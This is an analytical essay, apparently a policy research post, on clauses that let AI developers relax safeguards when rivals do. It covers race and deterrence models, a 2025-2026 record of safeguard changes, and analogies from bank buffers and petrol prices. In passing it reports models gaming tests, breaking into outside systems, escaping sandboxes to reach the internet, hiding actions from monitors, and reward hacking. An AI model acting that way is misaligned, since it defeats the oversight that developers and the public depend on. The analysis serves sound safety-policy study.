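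OpenAI's clause is exposed to this problem because it sets neither a minimum margin nor a minimum gap. But nobody knows how large the understatement would be, and OpenAI may never use the clause, or may relax its safeguards less than the clause allows.

### How much safety would competitors choose?

Models of AI races describe what developers would do if only self-interest restrained them. Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

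The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The paper calls *e* enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that value is above 1.

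When *μ* and the enmity *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, halving the enmity leads both to choose full safety.

As in the drift example, no team has to start out careless. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions a little at a time. The teams stop when the added risk of disaster from another cut would outweigh the advantage it gives them in the race, and the level of precaution they stop at could be very dangerous.

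The best argument for a strict limit on cuts is that it can stop developers from lowering their safeguards together. If self-interest would lead two developers to go from 80 to 50, an accurately measured stay-above rule keeps both at 80, because neither may cut first. Wholesale relaxation doesn't prevent this decline once either developer makes a cut.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety level rises with its lead over the second team. If the lead is Δ and the enmity between teams is *e*, the winner chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3. Anthropic's present policy follows some of the same logic, since its duty to delay when it is in front ends if it no longer has a significant lead.

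In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 50% when nobody knows them. This result doesn't count against transparency about safeguards, because better information about them would reduce the understatement that causes the drift.

The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. This is realistic for monitoring that takes a fifth of a company's computing power, but less so for a biology filter that refuses one request in 2,000. The competitive pressure to cut safeguards should therefore be strongest for monitoring, testing and security, where a rival's carelessness least justifies it.

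*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study what happens if developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less. If the winner gives away half, and each team considers the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.25 then raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.40.

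A disaster would still be more likely than not, but the direction is encouraging. Bova and colleagues also find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. They suggest that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed. Like the clauses in safety frameworks, it would then depend on what rivals do, but it would push developers to be more careful.

### What changes when developers can respond to each other?

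The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, but real developers can watch a rival and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk rises or stays the same as the leader moves further above the threshold.

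If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold to a slower pace, with a leader stopping some distance above the threshold and waiting. In between, both outcomes are stable, so each firm has good reason to do what it expects the other to do.

Suppose profits grow 20% a year when both firms race, safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm, and the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. By the paper's formula, two firms that are level with each other then earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing only if the risk is at least (1 − 0.5) × 20%, or 10% a year.

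Most people would consider even a 1% annual risk intolerable. The firms in the model accept so much risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that a slower pace would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society. Faster safety research helps too, but a race is still possible even when that research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their internal models until release. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react, so a slow pace is harder to sustain. Openness helps here, despite the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because each firm can check that the other is still holding back and respond to what it learns.

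This model applies only partly to matching clauses, because its firms choose their speed while safety advances by itself. But relaxing a costly safeguard is one way to go faster, and in the model, responding to a rival can support restraint as well as undermine it. Whether a clause can also deter a rival is a separate question.

More rivals probably make things worse, as Armstrong and colleagues find in most situations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with the related result that an industry puts more of its resources into speed when it splits into more firms. The 2026 paper divides the pressure to race into discounting (valuing early profits over later ones), the hazard that each developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. At least discounting would remain if every rival were perfectly careful.

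In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each country either pauses completely, with a safety level of 1, or races with a safety level of 0.85, which represents a 15% risk of catastrophe. Because an uncontrolled superintelligence can be worse for a country than losing the race, self-interest alone may lead it to pause. But a country that stops pausing goes straight to 0.85, whatever rule it follows, so the model can't be used to compare matching with wholesale relaxation.

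*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It models two identical players racing to go first, with safety improving at the same rate for both, regardless of what they do. A catastrophe hurts both players whoever causes it, so the shared loss cancels out when each decides whether to race. A preliminary analysis in the paper suggests that a player that invests more in safety research may have an extra reason to go first, because it trusts its own AI more. The paper calls this the Saviour's Trap. The same worry applies to Anthropic's argument that careful developers should stay at the front, though that argument may still be right.

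### Do people match each other downwards?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests part of this with real choices. Participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in a race against an opponent. Their choices depended on the opponent's earlier choices, who was ahead, and their own attitude to risk. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe.

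The matching occurred without any written clause, which suggests that a developer doesn't need one to lower its safeguards when a rival does. It also suggests that the first cut in safeguards will often come from a trailing company, whose less capable model gives the leaders little reason to relax theirs.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time in every round. Unsafe always gives the higher payoff in that round, but a company's private risk of a later penalty grows with the number of Unsafe choices. The paper extends the game to more than two companies and has leading language models play it. The models follow more extreme policies than people do.

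In this game, the risk falls on the player who takes it. In a real catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on other people, so companies might take more risks than the participants did. But companies also have to consider their reputation, customers, regulators and employees who object, none of which matter much in a short game.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces scores from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 safety index. In the existential safety category, which covers companies' plans and research for controlling very advanced AI, Anthropic scored 1.0, equivalent to a D. Google DeepMind scored 0.77, Meta 0.33 and xAI 0.23, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both scored 0. The more careful developers had evidently not fallen all the way to the level of the least careful, but the gap was small because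 the best grade was a D.

The table lists the main public moves since then and shortly before. "Down" includes weaker promises and weaker testing as well as weaker safeguards.

| Date | Developer | Move | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Gave METR little time to test two new models | Down |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time | Up |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed its ASL-3 security standard | Down |
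| July 2025 | OpenAI | Applied its High safeguards for biology for the first time | Up |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gave up its unconditional promise to pause | Down |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | Gave METR access to internal models | Up |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Halted training of its most capable models | Up |
| September to November 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Promised and then began embedded evaluations | Up |
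| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed its next training run | Up |

The first row concerns OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR complained that it had less time to test these models than earlier ones, and said that testing before release isn't enough to manage the risk. METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

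If rivals were copying OpenAI, we would expect them to cut their own testing or safeguards soon afterwards. About a month later, Anthropic weakened one requirement, on protecting model weights from theft by insiders, but it also strengthened its protection against biological misuse. OpenAI made a similar improvement in July. Anthropic moved in both directions within a single month, which is hard to reconcile with either a race to the bottom or a race to the top.

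Testing also changed markedly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports that each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). The developers also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names the four companies and describes a related exercise in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a malicious Claude.

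In the summer of 2026, other developers disclosed break-ins like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta disclosed one on 5 August. Google reported on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

None of these companies publicly used a rival's failure as an excuse to relax its safeguards. Anthropic's openness about its incidents may have raised the standard for everyone else, but Google's late disclosure suggests that the standard wasn't very binding.

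OpenAI gave up the most in response. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November account of its safety practices, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in a network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepts that this slows releases.

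### The clearest cases of matching upwards

The embedded evaluators are the best evidence that one developer has led another to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of results.

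In this case, a developer named the standard it was matching and began to meet it within about two months. But the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the industry in the same period, and OpenAI was also recovering from a very public failure. It might have brought in evaluators by November even if Anthropic had stayed silent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks a race to the top works. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates do, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom.

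This is plausible, although it comes from a chief executive describing his own company's good influence. The effect should be strongest for practices that job candidates can see. Few candidates can tell how well a company guards its weights or monitors its internal models, so a company could copy the visible practices and quietly cut the others.

Amodei also concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Anthropic is trying to deal with this by moving the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay gives Anthropic time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend.

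Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up about half of it. Mathur reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters that make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones and wants other companies to slow down too.

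On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

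A shared threshold would limit this drift because it wouldn't move when a rival's safeguards did. If A and B had agreed never to go below 60, both would be at 60 after eight moves and could go no lower, however badly they misjudged each other. For now, this is only a proposal. The two announcements came out on the same day, so they are unlikely to be responses to each other, though someone who saw only the dates might think one company had copied the other.

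### Why the record can't show what caused what

Similar moves often have a common cause. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biology safeguards in 2025, but their models were approaching dangerous levels of ability at about the same time, and each company's own framework required stronger protection at that point. They could have acted in the same order without paying attention to each other.

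In 2026 there were even more possible causes. The incidents alarmed the public, and Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support efforts to slow AI development. Anthropic had also just told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Amodei says that neither a safety incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay, but many other reasons remain possible.

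Money may have mattered too. KTVU reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. A company with that much money can afford to wait more easily than one that needs its next product to survive. HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic's shares rose 8% around the time of the announcement. Investors didn't obviously punish the decision, though a rise over such a short period could have had other causes.

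The record is also biased towards improvements, because companies announce stronger safeguards, while a cut or a lapse may become known only if somebody looks for it, as with Anthropic's contractor filters. The six upward moves and three downward ones in the table therefore don't show that safeguards improved twice as often as they got worse.

A stronger safeguard also doesn't always mean a safer product. If a developer raises its safeguards from 60 to 80 while its models become dangerous enough to need 95, it has improved but fallen further behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's risk likewise depends on the gap between capability and safety. Outsiders can seldom measure that gap without an agreed way to compare safeguards.

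There is also no comparison group, because by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all had some term in their frameworks that depended on what other developers did. We can't tell from the record whether matching clauses cause a race to the bottom, because it contains no clear case of matching downwards.

Better evidence would be a developer cutting a safeguard after a rival cut the same kind, with nothing else changed and the developer citing the rival as its reason. Anthropic's delay may test whether developers also match stronger safeguards. HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If a rival postponed its own training run and cited Anthropic, with no incident or new law to explain the decision, that would be stronger evidence of a race to the top than the embedded evaluators are.

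## What if safeguards fall quickly and return slowly?

If a developer cuts its safeguards as soon as a rival becomes careless but restores them slowly, a few short lapses by the rival can leave the developer poorly protected much of the time. Limiting the size of each cut makes the drop smaller but doesn't shorten the recovery. This matters for the clauses now in force because OpenAI's doesn't explicitly require the company to restore the safeguards it cuts.

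### Why restoring is slower than cutting

A developer can switch off a filter by changing a single setting, as the lapse with Anthropic's contractors showed.

Restoring a safeguard takes more work than removing it, because a company keeps changing its models and software while the safeguard is off. A filter tuned for one model may miss things the next model can do. Engineers then have to adapt the filter and test it against attackers who have had time to practise.

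Testing can turn up new problems. Before OpenAI restarted training in October 2026, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found before resuming training.

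Outside confirmation takes longer still. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but three weeks after training restarted, the two groups had not verified the fixes.

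Customers are a further obstacle, because restoring a filter takes away something they have started to rely on. OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra by starting strict. Fortune (2026) reports that only a small group of testers got the model's full cybersecurity abilities at first, and that OpenAI planned to widen access as it gained confidence. OpenAI also warned ordinary users that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. A developer that had relaxed its filters would instead have to tighten them for customers who could move to the careless rival.

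Restoring safeguards also requires people who know how they work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior people in safety or ethics who had recently left OpenAI, including the head of safety systems. Nothing suggests they left because of cuts to safeguards, but a company that neglected a safeguard for a year could easily lose the staff needed to rebuild it.

The developer also needs a reason to restore a safeguard first, because it takes on the burden immediately, even if its rival takes on none. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

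By the time a developer restores its old safeguards, they may no longer be enough. Anthropic says that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task, both get harder as models advance. Last year's safeguards would therefore not give the same protection with this year's model.

Some losses from relaxing safeguards are permanent. If a thief copies the model's weights while security is weak, improving security later won't get them back. This is another reason that any clause letting a developer relax safeguards in response to a competitor should not cover protection against theft.

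### How long did repairs take in 2026?

No developer has announced a cut to its safeguards under one of these clauses, so nobody has been able to measure how long restoring them takes. The closest evidence is how long OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in 2026 while they raised their protections to a new standard. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in simulated environments and is rewarded for success.

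| Developer | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| Anthropic, from April | Most new product features | Most teams had finished the security work by early summer |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, after the two-week pause had ended |
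| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

The times vary because OpenAI lifted its restrictions in stages. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its models from running code in its research clusters, then fairly quickly let them do so in a more limited way. It then examined each remaining workload separately. On 18 August, a significant number of those involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

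Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger repair. During the April freeze, the company rebuilt the system that runs its training environments and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could cheat. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

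Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work. Even with the extra staff, this part of the effort took two or three months.

These times may overstate how long a simple restoration takes, because both companies were building new protections instead of switching old ones back on. But they probably understate how long a developer would take after using a clause. OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped valuable work, so they had a reason to finish repairs quickly. A developer that has relaxed its safeguards keeps its model running and saves money for as long as it delays restoring them. I expect the same engineers would be much slower under those conditions.

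The pauses also show that a developer can always restore protection against new misuse immediately by withdrawing the model. Restoration is slow only if the developer keeps the model in use while it rebuilds the safeguards.

### A model of the shortfall

Suppose a rival is careless with probability *p* in each period, perhaps a quarter of a year. If it is, we immediately drop our safeguards by the full gap *G*. If it isn't, we close a fraction *u* of the remaining gap.

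Let *S* be our average shortfall, meaning how far below our normal level we are in a typical period. With probability *p*, the next shortfall is *G*. With probability 1 − *p*, it is (1 − *u*) times the present one. In the long run the average has to reproduce itself:

*S* = *pG* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)*S*

Solving for *S* gives

*S* = *pG* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*))

If the rival is careless a tenth of the time and we restore everything as soon as it improves (*u* = 1), the average shortfall is 0.10*G*. If we restore only a tenth of the gap per period (*u* = 0.1), the average shortfall is (0.1/0.19)*G*, or about 0.53*G*, which is more than five times as large even though the rival is careless equally often.

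The table gives the average shortfall in points for a developer that starts at 80 and whose rival falls to 40 when careless. The stay-above rule has a margin of 5.

| Gap closed per careful period | Average shortfall as a share of *G* | Wholesale relaxation (*G* = 80) | Proportional matching (*G* = 40) | Stay-above rule (*G* = 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.10 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Half | 0.18 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
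| A tenth | 0.53 | 42.1 | 21.1 | 18.4 |

Proportional matching halves *G* here, and faster restoration reduces the average share of *G* lost, so neither can replace the other. A developer that matches its rival but recovers slowly has an average shortfall of 21 points, compared with 8 points for one that drops to 0 and recovers immediately. However, the second developer spends one period in ten with no safeguards, which the average doesn't show.

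The result depends on how the rival's lapses are timed. The formula assumes that they come at random, so a new one often begins before we have restored our safeguards after the last. If the rival instead lapsed for ten consecutive periods in every hundred, the average shortfall with slow restoration would be only about 0.19*G*. Frequent short lapses are therefore more dangerous than rare long ones, and a developer that ignored the short ones would avoid most of the shortfall.

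The model also assumes that the level of safeguards we need stays the same. Suppose instead that more capable AI systems raise it by one point per period, and we still close a tenth of the gap each time. We would settle 10 points below the level we need (the one-point rise divided by 0.1), even if the rival were never careless.

### How two developers can get stuck

So far, the rival has improved its safeguards on its own and we have followed. But if two developers each match the other, neither has to improve.

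Suppose A and B are both at 80 under proportional matching, and a careless developer, C, releases an equally dangerous model at 40. A and B drop to 40, and C then withdraws its model. A and B can each stay at 40 because the other is at 40. They would also be keeping their promises if they were both at 60 or both at 80, so their level depends entirely on past events, in this case the release of a model that C has since withdrawn.

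The trigger still applies even though A and B now have comparable safeguards, because A has to compare B with the 80 that A originally required, and B still falls short of that. If developers used their own reduced levels as the standard, any developer that matched a rival would immediately lose its permission to do so.

A stay-above rule can restore both developers' safeguards if it applies continuously and covers every rival. Suppose A and B are both at 45 and each must stay at least 5 points above the other. A rises to 50, so B has to rise to 55. They continue in turn until both are back at 80 after eight moves. If each reviews its safeguards twice a year, this takes two years.

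The climb fails if each developer has promised only to exceed C's safeguards. OpenAI's phrase "the other AI developer" seems to mean the one whose model triggered the clause, in which case OpenAI would have no duty to exceed anyone else's safeguards. The climb also fails if A and B underrate each other's safeguards by at least the full margin, because each will then think it is already far enough ahead.

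If no rule forces A and B to return to 80, what happens depends on what they want. If both would rather be at 80 together than at 40 together, and neither wants to undercut the other, they need only some assurance that they will move at the same time. If each would prefer to stay at 40 whatever the other does, a promise to move together won't hold without checks and penalties.

Real developers seem to face some of both problems. OpenAI has complained about pausing without knowing other laboratories' standards, which is an assurance problem. Anthropic says that preventing a race to the bottom across the field requires government and industry to coordinate in a way outsiders can verify.

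On the other hand, both companies strengthened their safeguards in 2026 without waiting for each other. Much of this work followed the discovery that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had started earlier, in April, because its models were becoming a target for well-resourced attackers and it had found faults in its training environments. None of these reasons depended on a rival's level of safeguards, but two developers at 40 might have no such reason to strengthen theirs.

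### Bank buffers: a slow return by design

Bank regulation has the same difference in speed by design. The Basel III standards, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 2010, include a countercyclical capital buffer. This is extra capital (shareholders' money and retained profits, which can absorb losses) that banks must hold when lending is growing dangerously fast. National authorities normally set it between 0 and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. They announce an increase up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to raise the money, but a reduction takes effect immediately.

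The Bank of England used this power at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 11 March 2020, its Financial Policy Committee cut the buffer from 1% to 0% and cancelled a planned increase to 2%. In December 2021 it decided to raise the buffer back to 1%, effective December 2022. The buffer reached 2% in July 2023.

The cut therefore took effect at once, but the return to the old level took 33 months. The committee took 21 months to decide to start, and the notice period took the other 12. Sweden's authority cut its buffer from 2.5% to 0 in March 2020 and in June 2023 raised it to 2%, which it now regards as the normal level.

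This supports the assumption that *u* can be small even when the people in charge want to restore protection. It also suggests that a deadline for carrying out a restoration isn't enough, because much of the delay can come before anyone decides to restore the safeguards.

The comparison has limits. Regulators build up this buffer so that banks can use it in a crisis, and releasing it helps banks keep lending. The committee deliberately kept it at 0 while the economy was weak. AI safeguards aren't meant to be dropped when a rival is careless, and the public gains much less when they are. A public authority also sets the buffer for all the banks it covers at once, so no bank has to go first. Two AI developers that base their safeguards on each other's have no such authority, so they could take longer to restore them than the banks took to restore the buffer.

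Another Basel rule is a more useful model. Banks must hold a separate capital conservation buffer of 2.5%, and a bank that dips into it faces limits on how much of its profit it can pay out in dividends and bonuses. The limits tighten as the buffer shrinks, until the bank has to keep all its earnings. The bank can use the buffer whenever it needs to, but it has a reason to rebuild it quickly. An AI developer could promise not to start training a more capable model until it had restored the safeguards it had cut. During the pandemic, regulators worried that banks were too reluctant to use their buffers, partly because of these limits, but a similar reluctance to cut AI safeguards would mostly be welcome.

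### Prices that rise faster than they fall

Economists have found a similar pattern in prices, even though no rule creates it. In a 1997 study of American petrol prices, Severin Borenstein, Colin Cameron and Richard Gilbert found that nearly all of a rise in the price of crude oil passed into pump prices within four weeks, while a fall took about eight.

Sam Peltzman studied 77 consumer goods and 165 producer goods in *Prices Rise Faster than They Fall* (2000) and found the pattern named in the title in more than two thirds of the markets. On average, the immediate price response to a cost increase was at least twice the response to a decrease, and the difference lasted at least five to eight months.

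Borenstein and his colleagues consider one explanation that resembles the trap above. When costs fall, each petrol station can keep its old price until it sees from its sales that a competitor has undercut it. The old price serves as a reference point without any agreement between stations. Two developers at 40 could use each other's level in the same way.

But Peltzman's results count against weak competition as a simple explanation, since the pattern was no stronger in markets with fewer competitors. He also found no asymmetry in how a single supermarket chain responded to its own costs. Nobody has a fully convincing explanation, so the price studies show that unequal speeds are common in markets but not that they must appear in AI.

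If anything, the difference in speed should be larger for hidden safeguards. Petrol prices eventually come down because drivers can see them and go elsewhere. Customers can't see most of a developer's security and internal monitoring, so they can't punish a slow return.

### Making cuts expire

One remedy is for every cut to lapse after a fixed time unless the developer renews it with fresh evidence that the rival is still careless. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the safeguards low. OpenAI applies similar logic to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, so that a run without it would stop.

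The average shortfall depends on how long each cut lasts. Suppose each lapse by the rival allows a cut that lasts *k* periods, after which we restore everything, and any new lapse restarts the clock. We are at the full shortfall whenever the rival has lapsed in the last *k* periods, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1, the average shortfall is 0.10*G* if cuts last one period, 0.34*G* if they last four and 0.52*G* if they last seven. A seven-period term produces about the same average shortfall as having no term and closing a tenth of the gap each period.

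The main drawback of a short term is repeated work. If OpenAI had to confirm rigorously every quarter that a rival's safeguards fell short, it would need new tests each time, and customers would never know how long the looser service would last. Renewal could also become a formality, particularly if the same executives who wanted the safeguards relaxed approved each renewal.

An expiry date for relaxing a safeguard doesn't help if the safeguard isn't ready by then. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, argues that careful pacing means taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. A good clause would set a date and require the developer to suspend the model if the safeguards aren't back by then. The developer could avoid most suspensions by keeping a relaxed filter running without letting it block anything, so that engineers could maintain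 it and turn blocking back on at short notice. The developer would still pay for the computing power, but the filter would no longer inconvenience customers.

### Tying restoration to the rival's level

A developer could instead promise to raise its safeguards whenever the rival raises its own. If the rival goes from 40 to 60, proportional matching would require 60 within a set time, and a stay-above rule with a margin of 5 would require 65. This fits the marginal-risk argument, since attackers can then get less help from the rival.

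A deadline for restoring safeguards after a rival improves requires the developer to keep watching the rival, which is expensive and, for the rival's security and internal monitoring, mostly impossible. The developer also has no reason to look hard for evidence of improvement. It would be better if the rival could start the deadline itself by showing a neutral tester that it had improved.

This rule doesn't help when two developers are each waiting for the other to raise its safeguards, because neither level rises. To solve that, the clause has to name the rival whose conduct triggered the cut. Once that rival improves or withdraws its model, the developer must return to its own original level, whatever other companies are doing. In the example, C's withdrawal would require both A and B to return to 80. The drawback is that A might have to return to 80 while B breaks its promise and stays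 at 40. A would then need to show that B's conduct justified a new cut.

### Equal time limits in both directions

A developer that can't restore its safeguards faster can cut them more slowly. Suppose that when the rival is careless, we close only a fraction *d* of the distance to the full drop in each period, instead of dropping all at once. The average shortfall becomes

*S* = *pdG* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*u*)

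If safeguards fall and return at the same speed (*d* = *u*), the average shortfall is *pG*, whatever that speed is. With *p* = 0.1 and both speeds at a tenth, it is 0.10*G*, the same as with immediate restoration, compared with 0.53*G* in the original model. The damage in the original model therefore comes from the difference between the speeds, and a slow recovery doesn't raise the average shortfall if the fall is equally slow.

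This seems the most practical of the three remedies, because delaying a cut requires no engineering. A clause could require 90 days' notice before a cut takes effect and allow no more than 90 days to reverse it. Because a rival's lapse could end before the cut begins, the developer should have to confirm, on the day the notice ends, that the lapse is continuing. Many short lapses would then never lead to a cut.

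The 90-day wait burdens the careful developer, which has to keep its full safeguards while its rival does not. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so 90 days of monitoring would use as much as running those models for 18 days. The developer might also lose some customers. If nearly all attackers had already switched to the rival's model, the wait would do little to protect the public, but the developer could also show most easily in that case that cutting safeguards was harmless.

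## Which rule gives a rival more reason not to cut safeguards?

Proportional matching gives a rival the steadiest reason not to cut safeguards, because each further cut leads the other developer to cut in proportion. Wholesale relaxation strongly discourages the first cut but gives a rival that has already cut no reason to stop. A stay-above rule lets the rival cut by the size of the margin without consequence. None of the three rules deters a rival that doesn't care about other developers' safeguards.

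### When matching makes a cut unprofitable

We can read a competitor-conditional clause as a developer's threat to lower its safeguards if a rival lowers its own. The threat deters the rival only if the rival would lose something when the developer carries it out. The rival might, because a catastrophe caused by the developer's model could bring harsh regulation on the whole industry and could also harm the rival's staff.

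Suppose there are two developers, and each unit of safeguards costs the one that maintains it *c* per period and gives both a benefit *v*. If *c* is above *v*, each developer gains by cutting a unit, whatever the other does. If *c* is also below 2*v*, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both do better when both keep the unit than when both cut it.

A rival that cuts one unit for good saves *c* and loses *v*, so it gains *c* − *v* in every period. We answer one period later by cutting *k* units, which costs the rival *kv* in every period from then on. Let *d* be the discount factor, meaning how much the rival values a gain next period compared with the same gain now. Its gains are worth (*c* − *v*)/(1 − *d*) in total and its losses *dkv*/(1 − *d*), so the cut doesn't pay if

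*k* ≥ (*c* − *v*)/(*dv*)

With *c* = 3, *v* = 2 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1/1.8, about 0.56. A one-unit cut gains the rival 10 in total, but full matching (*k* = 1) takes away 18. We could answer a 10-point cut with a 6-point one (*k* = 0.6) and still leave the rival worse off.

The condition is the same for a cut that lasts one period, provided we restore our safeguards just as quickly. The rival gains 1 and then loses 1.8. If we close only a tenth of the gap per period, its loss rises to about 9.5, so slow restoration is a stronger threat. But prompt restoration already deters the rival in this example, and slow restoration would leave the public with ten times the shortfall.

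### When full matching is too weak

Each row of the table changes one thing in the example. Full matching fails wherever the required response is above 1.

| Change | Units we must cut per unit of the rival's cut |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| The safeguard costs 3.9 instead of 3 | 1.06 |
| We answer after seven periods instead of one | 1.05 |
| We notice only half of all cuts | 1.11 |
| The rival's discount factor is 0.4 | 1.25 |

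If a period is a quarter, seven periods are 21 months. Other developers would probably notice a weak filter on a rival's public product in that time, but the rival could easily hide weak security for that long. A discount factor of 0.4 might describe a company that is running out of money or one that expects somebody to win the race within the year. Such companies are probably the most likely to cut safeguards.

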